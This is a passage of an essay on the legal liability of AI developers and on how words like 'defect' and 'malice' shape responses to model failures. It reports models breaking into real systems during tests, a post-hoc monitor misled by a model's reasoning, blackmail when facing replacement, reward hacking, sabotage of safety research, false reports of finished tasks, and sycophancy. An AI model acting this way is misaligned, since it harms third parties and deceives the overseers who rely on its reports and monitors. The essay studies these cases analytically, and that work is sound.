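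*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program met an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Courts have long used both methods with people. They treat someone who knows that his act is practically certain to cause injury as if he had intended the injury, and they judge a careless driver by what a reasonable driver would have done, whatever he was thinking.

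The people behind the program could become liable if it acted on their behalf, if they trained or supervised it carelessly, or if they offered it to others when they should have known it might do harm. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care by replacing a person with a program. A financial adviser who must put her clients' interests first would have to meet the same standard if software gave the advice.

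They also explain that the law sometimes considers a defendant's actual state of mind because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet about things the public should hear. They see no reason to give a program the same allowance, since it has no liberty to protect and isn't frightened into silence. Even if functionalists are right that some models want things, this argument would fail only if those models had an interest in liberty.

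Liability may still restrict speech. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to refuse questions about politicians, and readers would lose true information along with false. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' rights but think these can't justify a more lenient test for a program with no state of mind. Their standard is a better safeguard because it requires only reasonable precautions.

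ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because it found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. The court noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. It could reach that result without asking what ChatGPT believed about Walters.

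Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, make more use of ascribed intentions. They would have courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate AI's status as a legal person from the attribution of intent and responsibility, so the intent can count against a developer or user without the AI having any rights. That could be useful where a statute requires intent and negligence isn't enough. But if courts already hold developers to a standard of reasonable care, it will often be unnecessary.

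### The defence that the AI did it

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but refused to give Moffatt a refund.

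In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

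Rivers found that Air Canada was negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so he didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was at fault. The decision is a weak precedent, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada barely argued the point. Even so, a higher court seems very unlikely to accept the airline's position.

California's legislature ruled out the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. Technology and business groups objected that the bill might also stop companies from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final law, Civil Code section 1714.46, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and partly meets that objection. It bars the defence for anyone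 who developed, modified or used an AI system, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow, and it may be hard to apply. A company cannot plead that its model acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. In a case about a model that behaved unpredictably, these could be nearly the same argument. They differ when the developer knew of the tendency, because the caterer could then defeat the second argument by producing the developer's own test results.

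Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personality to AI, and to other things such as animals and inanimate objects. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same for AI systems and also declare them nonsentient. Legislatures have the power to decide whether a machine may own property or be sued, but passing a law can't determine whether it feels anything.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, combines the two approaches. It would prevent an AI model from being a party to a lawsuit, and a developer from defending itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or had "intelligence, understanding, or intent". So even if a model were fully responsible for what it did, its developer would be no less liable. The bill would also declare the development of the most advanced models abnormally dangerous,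 which would put their developers in much the same position as the tiger's owner.

Denying personhood to AI doesn't by itself identify who should pay. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that the debate should be about enforcement rather than personhood. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents act with no identifiable person in that role. If an anonymous customer sets an agent running and disappears, a ban on AI personhood won't help the agent's victims find the customer.

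### Chatbots as defective products

Recent lawsuits over suicides have mostly treated chatbots as badly designed products. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the distinction. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design encouraged dependence and that the company had failed to warn users about it. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product.

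The legal questions in both families' cases were whether the companies could have designed their products more safely and what they should have told people. Neither family needed to prove that a chatbot was cruel, though a reader of the transcripts might find some of the replies callous. Proving that an alternative design would have been safer may be easier for software than for most products, because engineers can give the same prompts to a differently trained model and compare the answers.

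The manufacturer may be harder to identify when a customer has fine-tuned the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. According to the institute's summary (2026), the alteration must also be unforeseeable. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models could hardly claim now that emergent misalignment is unforeseeable.

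### Europe and the US Congress

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The injured cook would have a claim, but the directive would not cover the caterer's missing insurance payment. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume that it was, provided a defect seems likely.

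A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. A developer that found the harmful tendency in its own tests can't use that defence, so what it knew can matter even under strict liability.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes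 growing concern about harm that AI agents do during testing. A model that isn't yet on the market may also fall outside the Product Liability Directive, in which case victims would have to rely on national law.

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill whose text is on congress.wiki, would apply the test of a reasonable alternative design to AI systems nationwide. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, perhaps including AB 316. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

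The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, presented it in November as a minimum that states could add to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill was still a draft in early December. It would most clearly help a company whose systems a model broke into during a test, as happened in the Claude incidents of 2026. It probably wouldn't help the caterer, because she was the developer's customer, not a third party.

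The word "unintended" means that developers cannot excuse themselves by saying they meant no harm. Developers rarely want their models to attack anyone, so a rule that required intent would hardly ever apply. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) takes the opposite approach. According to the bill's summary, a developer that had published its safety plans would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill went to the state senate's Assignments Committee in February 2026. Under such a law, victims would depend heavily on proof that the developer knew about a dangerous tendency and released the model anyway.

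### Punishing the model itself

A few legal scholars have asked whether courts could convict an AI system of a crime. Most serious crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy argued that an AI could meet both conditions, because the law usually requires only things like knowledge and purpose, and a machine can take in facts and pursue a goal. He also described two ways to convict people instead. Someone who uses an AI to steal may be liable for the theft, as if they had sent a small child to do it, and a programmer may be liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of the program.

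In 2020 Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor examined whether an AI could act criminally, have the required state of mind and have the capacities needed for responsibility. One of their examples was the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that bought random goods, including ecstasy pills, on an illegal online market. Swiss police seized the machine and later returned it without the pills. The artists weren't prosecuted, so no court ruled on the case.

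Courts already convict psychopaths, which leads Nerantzi to ask whether criminal responsibility should depend on moral agency. But a court that could convict a model would still need a reason to punish it.

Hallevy suggests that deleting an AI could replace the death penalty and switching it off for a time could replace prison. Either would make the public safer if it applied to every copy, but so would a product recall, which needs no trial. As punishments, they take nothing from a model that has no interests. Fines are no better, because a model owns nothing. If the law let it own money to pay fines, the developer could give it very little.

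The threat of punishment may also fail to deter a model. Prison deters a burglar because he can imagine being there and wants to avoid it. A model might learn from its training text that courts delete criminal models, but this would change its behaviour only if it cared about being deleted. A model that cared too much might try to hide what it had done. Developers can discourage the behaviour more directly by retraining the model.

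In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch made a careful case for punishing AI but ultimately rejected the idea. They argue that it is coherent. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own, by treating employees' states of mind as the company's, and some offences require no guilty mind at all. Convicting an AI might also express public condemnation and give its developer a reason to be careful. But it would require radical changes to the law and could have significant drawbacks, so they prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Their conclusion seems right, particularly since fining the developer directly would give it the same reason to be careful.

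*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey the law. This approach doesn't require a theory of guilt, because a model that refuses to open a stranger's bank account is useful whether it respects the stranger's rights or has only learned to refuse.

### Would a guilty model change who pays?

Suppose a jury found the caterer's AI assistant morally to blame, and the law let the jury assign 40% of the fault to the assistant and 60% to the developer. In many American states, a defendant in a case like this pays only its own share. The developer would pay $120,000 of the $200,000, and the caterer would bear the other $80,000 herself because the assistant has no money. She would therefore recover less than if the developer were the only party that could be held at fault.

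The law could make the developer also pay the model's share of the damages, as an employer does for an employee. The model's fault might then increase what the developer owes, because vicarious liability would require a wrong by the model. Even if a model is blameworthy, legislators and judges still have to decide whether its fault counts in law and, if it does, who pays for it.

A developer might still try to avoid liability by calling its model malicious. An employer usually isn't liable when a driver leaves his route to settle a private grudge, and a developer could claim that its model likewise abandoned its job out of spite. But unlike the driver, a model has no life outside its work, only the dispositions that came from its training. The developer might also argue that the model's malice broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's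 unforeseeable crime sometimes does. AB 316 seems designed to block this argument in California, and elsewhere it would fail if the developer knew of the model's dispositions.

The word "malicious" is more likely to hurt the developer. If an engineer writes in an email that the model is a malicious liar and the company releases it a week later, the caterer's lawyer will read the email to the jury. The email would suggest that the company foresaw the harm, had something to warn customers about, and may have been reckless. The company could reply that the engineer was exaggerating or speaking loosely, and the jury might believe it, since "malicious" has no agreed meaning for a model. The company would find it much harder to explain away a report that the assistant falsely claimed to have finished a task in one out of every hundred cases.

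A developer that never looks for faults, so that it has nothing to write down, can be negligent for not looking, and it will have no evidence of care when something goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting risks reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible if the developer records a tendency and then corrects it, warns its customers or delays the release. If the developer does nothing about the tendency, as the caterer's did, the record is the best evidence against it.

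## How does the choice of words affect what developers do?

An engineer who writes that an assistant is a liar creates a record that a jury could read, and also indicates where she would look for the fault. For example, the caterer's assistant claimed to have renewed insurance policies when it hadn't. An engineer who uses a defect framing and calls this a reporting fault will probably notice that nothing checks with the insurer, and add a check. One who uses a blame-like framing and calls the model dishonest is more likely to ask why it claims to have done things it hasn't, and to look at what its training rewarded.

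People who call a problem a defect tend to change settings, isolate the system or filter its output, while those who call it a vice tend to change the model's training and the values it teaches. Both descriptions can still lead to the same repair. If a scoring program gave full marks for any message saying a task was finished, the program was defective and also taught the model to be dishonest, so developers should fix it under either description. The choice of words does the most harm when it leads someone to stop investigating too soon. If a model acts recklessly on an open network, for example, a developer who settles for one explanation may only close the network or only retrain the model.

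### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own security tests and found three intrusions into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access and had set no limits on where it could search, so it took real companies for part of the exercise. Most of the remedies fitted this diagnosis, including plans to monitor tests more closely and check suppliers' work more rigorously. But Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 had gone too far whatever it believed, and promised more training on this. It was already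 talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, about an outside review.

The July account treated Claude's behavior as a defect, but its diagnosis relied on a claim about the model's mind. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the real systems were simulated, which is the kind of excuse people make for a person, not for a faulty machine. When the claim about belief failed, the diagnosis lost much of its support.

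The change came in stages. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A day later, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, still attributed the intrusions to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. On 9 September, after studying the models' written reasoning more closely, questioning them and re-running edited transcripts, Anthropic withdrew the July account and reported that it had found biased reasoning and recklessness. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

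| Area | Under way before 9 September | Reported on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tighter isolation; prompts that state what is off limits | Tests for recklessness and biased reasoning, including a task with no permitted solution |
| Training | Removal of tasks that reward cheating; some practice in respecting limits | More tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle |
| Monitoring | Live blocking of escape attempts; wider checks of transcripts | An extra monitor for similar incidents; work on monitors that biased reasoning can't mislead |
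| Outside investigation | Talks with METR | A signed agreement, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff |

Some of what is in the last column did not follow from the new diagnosis. The agreement with METR completed a plan from July, and much of the work on training predates the incidents. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to fool its scoring. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Newer models were also less prone to biased reasoning before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so the September diagnosis can't have caused that improvement.

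The new diagnosis did lead to a discovery about monitoring. Anthropic had a monitor that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated remarks about a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An engineer looking only for open network connections would have had no reason to try this.

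Anthropic also reconsidered its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first had trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it earned a reward only by giving up. The second had not, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic released the second because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8, against about 4.1 for the released model. Calling the model reckless helped to reveal the developer's own mistake in this case, although critics worry that such language lets developers escape criticism.

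### Grok and GPT-4o

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company traced the posts to a code change that was "independent of the underlying language model" and had been active for 16 hours. The company said it had since removed the code.

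In another part of the statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI identifies particular lines in Grok's instructions. In these lines, xAI had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company found the lines by experiment and concluded that they had steered Grok to "ignore its core values". It thus described the effect of a defect in the instructions as a moral lapse.

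The experiments are good evidence that the instructions contributed, but they don't rule out that the model did too. Most people whose boss told them to be blunt and match the tone of the room would not start praising Hitler. xAI could have tested how much was due to Grok by giving the same instructions to other companies' models. The historian Angus Johnston also objected that Grok had started the antisemitism in one widely shared thread. If he is right, an instruction to mirror other people's posts can't be the whole explanation, and removing it may not fully fix the problem.

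OpenAI had a milder failure that April, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

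Willison compared this account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The phrase mixes the two framings, and so does OpenAI's explanation. "Sycophantic" describes a person's character, but OpenAI traced the cause to its reward signals and took responsibility for the release. The word was still useful because it named something to test for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It promised to add one and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch. Those checks apply to later models too, whereas deleting a bad line from Grok's instructions prevents only the behaviour which that line caused.

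### Asking for the bad behaviour

Words have a more direct effect during training, because the model learns from them. Two teams tested a way of using this in October 2025, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*: Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). The method has four steps:

1. Take training examples that contain a fault, such as programs that pass a test by simply returning the answer it expects.
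2. Add a sentence to each prompt that asks for the fault, for instance by saying that the code should work only on that test.
3. Fine-tune the model on the same faulty answers.
4. Leave the sentence out when people use the model.

Wichers and colleagues trained a small model only on cheating programs like these. With two of the four added instructions they tried, the model was better at writing correct programs after the training than before. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

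They offer a rough formula for why it works. Let *T* be how often the training examples show the fault, *E* how often the untrained model shows it when the instruction asks for it, and *k* the share of any change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Training with the instruction then changes the model's ordinary behaviour by *k* × (*T* − *E*). Suppose a model never cheats unless asked, and training without an instruction would make it cheat 90% of the time. If an instruction already makes it cheat 80% of the time, training has only 10 percentage points left to add. With *k* at 0.9, the model will cheat on 9% of ordinary tasks instead of 90%. (These figures are invented.)

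The formula implies that the instructions that best bring out a fault before training should best prevent it afterwards. In four of five comparisons, the correlation between these two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the instructions made it cheat.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three normally caused some broad misalignment. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated it for all three, though the models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

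Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's training. The model also became misaligned in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

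A training prompt can improve a model's later behavior without excusing bad behavior. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that called the model evil, and the model still behaved better afterwards. In another experiment they trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half, it stopped replying in Spanish. Permission can't explain this result, because speaking Spanish isn't wrong. Their explanation is that the added sentence makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. Permission may still have played a part in Anthropic's study. Perhaps a model that cheats with permission doesn't take on the character of a cheat, just as a girl who lies in a card game that requires bluffing doesn't become a liar.

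The experiments show that how an act is described during training can affect which tendencies a model acquires from it. Developers therefore have reason to choose the description carefully, even if they think blaming a model is nonsense. The experiments don't show whether models deserve blame, or even whether they respond to it.

The protection is also incomplete. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and the method made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on models trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography. One added prompt reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%. With a different prompt, no model called itself Hitler in ordinary use, but when the researchers added that prompt again, the rate rose to 90%.

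*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that uses an invented word to mark the bad behaviour. On questions like those in training, the model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. Negating the original prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour, which would be odd if the model had understood the prompt as permission. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise reports that the method makes a behaviour less common by default, but that the behaviour can still be brought out.

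### Teaching a model to own up

Developers also tell models how to regard their own faults. Anthropic does this in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The company asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. It also hopes that Claude can discover flaws in itself without giving up its deeper values. This matters in practice because, in emergent misalignment, a narrow fault spreads to the rest of a model's behaviour.

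The ideal in the passage includes nearly everything we want from a responsible person except the painful guilt that some victims also want. But Claude's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so Anthropic has to do most of the learning, by finding the mistake and changing the training.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer. This second message lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

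Confession training gives a model a limited form of answerability. Unlike most software, the model can report that it fell short, but the training mainly rewards accuracy about what happened, not the ability to justify it. It doesn't commit the model to doing better, and OpenAI presents it as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. The reports are useful to developers, but a model that reports its bad behaviour and continues it hasn't taken responsibility for that behaviour.

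### Does mental language mislead researchers?

Some researchers think that the language of lies, beliefs and schemes does more harm than good. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of AI "scheming", meaning the secret pursuit of aims that developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to combine signs into sentences, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the videos and saw that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues fear that AI researchers are repeating that period's mistakes by attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking anecdotes and lacking a clear theory of what they are looking for.

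In *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026), the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa makes a related criticism of Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". Models in that study played the part of a company's AI agent, and some resorted to blackmail when this was the only way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic compared them to a trusted employee who begins to work against the company. Costa argues that calling the system an agent builds into the experiment what the researchers later claim to discover. She thinks such language also interferes with the results. Following Nietzsche, she traces the habit to grammar, which gives every verb a subject even when nothing performs the action, as in "it is raining".

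A test in which an agent faces replacement and finds a compromising secret is open to criticism, because the story makes blackmail an obvious next step. Researchers can check how much the story matters by removing the threat of replacement or the secret. But a model with access to a real mailbox could send someone a real threat even if it is only continuing a story. Developers need to predict when this will happen, and describing models in mental terms is worthwhile if it helps them do so.

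The choice of words sometimes affects what developers try. Tan and colleagues suspected that models picked up malice from their training data, and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt worked even on harmless data about eccentric tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos. A prompt worded much like one of their successful ones, but with no mention of a fault, did not work. Someone who thought of the training data only as flawed code would have had little reason to expect a sentence about malice to work on the data about tastes too. The persona selection model, on which training brings out one character or another, makes sense of this result.

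Other results fit that theory less well. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. Wichers and colleagues tested a prompt against flattery that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and found that changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Our ordinary idea of character would not lead us to expect this. Thinking about personas can suggest prompts to try, but developers still have to measure whether they work.

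In July, Anthropic made the kind of mistake Summerfield and colleagues describe, although its mental language was charitable. The company inferred a belief from what the model wrote, but that belief predicted the model's actions poorly. "Biased reasoning" is also mental language, but Anthropic gave it a scoring scale, so researchers can compare models and see whether training helps. An engineer who only calls a model malicious gives her colleagues much less useful information.

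### Reviewing incidents without blame

In July, Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A postmortem is a review of what went wrong, and software companies adopted the blameless kind partly from aviation and medicine. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and their colleagues then make the same ones. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally doesn't impose a penalty.

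Many hospitals follow an approach called "just culture", which still blames staff in some cases. If a nurse picks up the wrong one of two nearly identical bottles, the hospital supports her and changes the labels. If she knowingly skips the check on a dangerous drug so she can leave early, the hospital may discipline her.

The nurse's case suggests that a review like this does not require Strawson's objective attitude. The investigators ask her why she thought she had the right bottle, and her answer may persuade them that anyone would have thought the same.

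The investigators give up sanctions and, as far as they can, anger, but they still treat the nurse as answerable. If they took a wholly objective attitude, they would study her the same way they study the machine that printed the labels. She may also feel guilty and apologise to the patient, and a blameless review is no reason to tell her she shouldn't.

People who investigate a model are closer to the objective attitude. Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 for its reasons, but they treated the answers as data, alongside re-runs and measurements of the network's internal activity. They had good reason to, because the answers changed depending on who the model was told would read them.

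The case for not punishing honest reports also applies to models, but in a different form. If admitting misconduct lowers a model's score, training can teach the model to conceal it, even if the model fears nothing. OpenAI therefore scores confessions separately. For a similar reason, Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, though it found that some training runs had done so by accident. When Anthropic built a detector for escape attempts during training, it also took care not to give the model an incentive to evade the detector.

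The exception for recklessness is harder to apply. Anthropic found recklessness in Mythos 5. A hospital might discipline a reckless nurse to give her a reason to be more careful, but a developer can make a model more careful by retraining it, and a reprimand would add nothing.

The exception still matters for the people involved. A blameless review suits an engineer who left a connection open through a misunderstanding, but not an executive who knowingly released a dangerous model. Anthropic attributes its choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 to imperfect information, which would make that choice excusable. An outside investigator with access to the staff who made the choice is better placed to judge this than the company.
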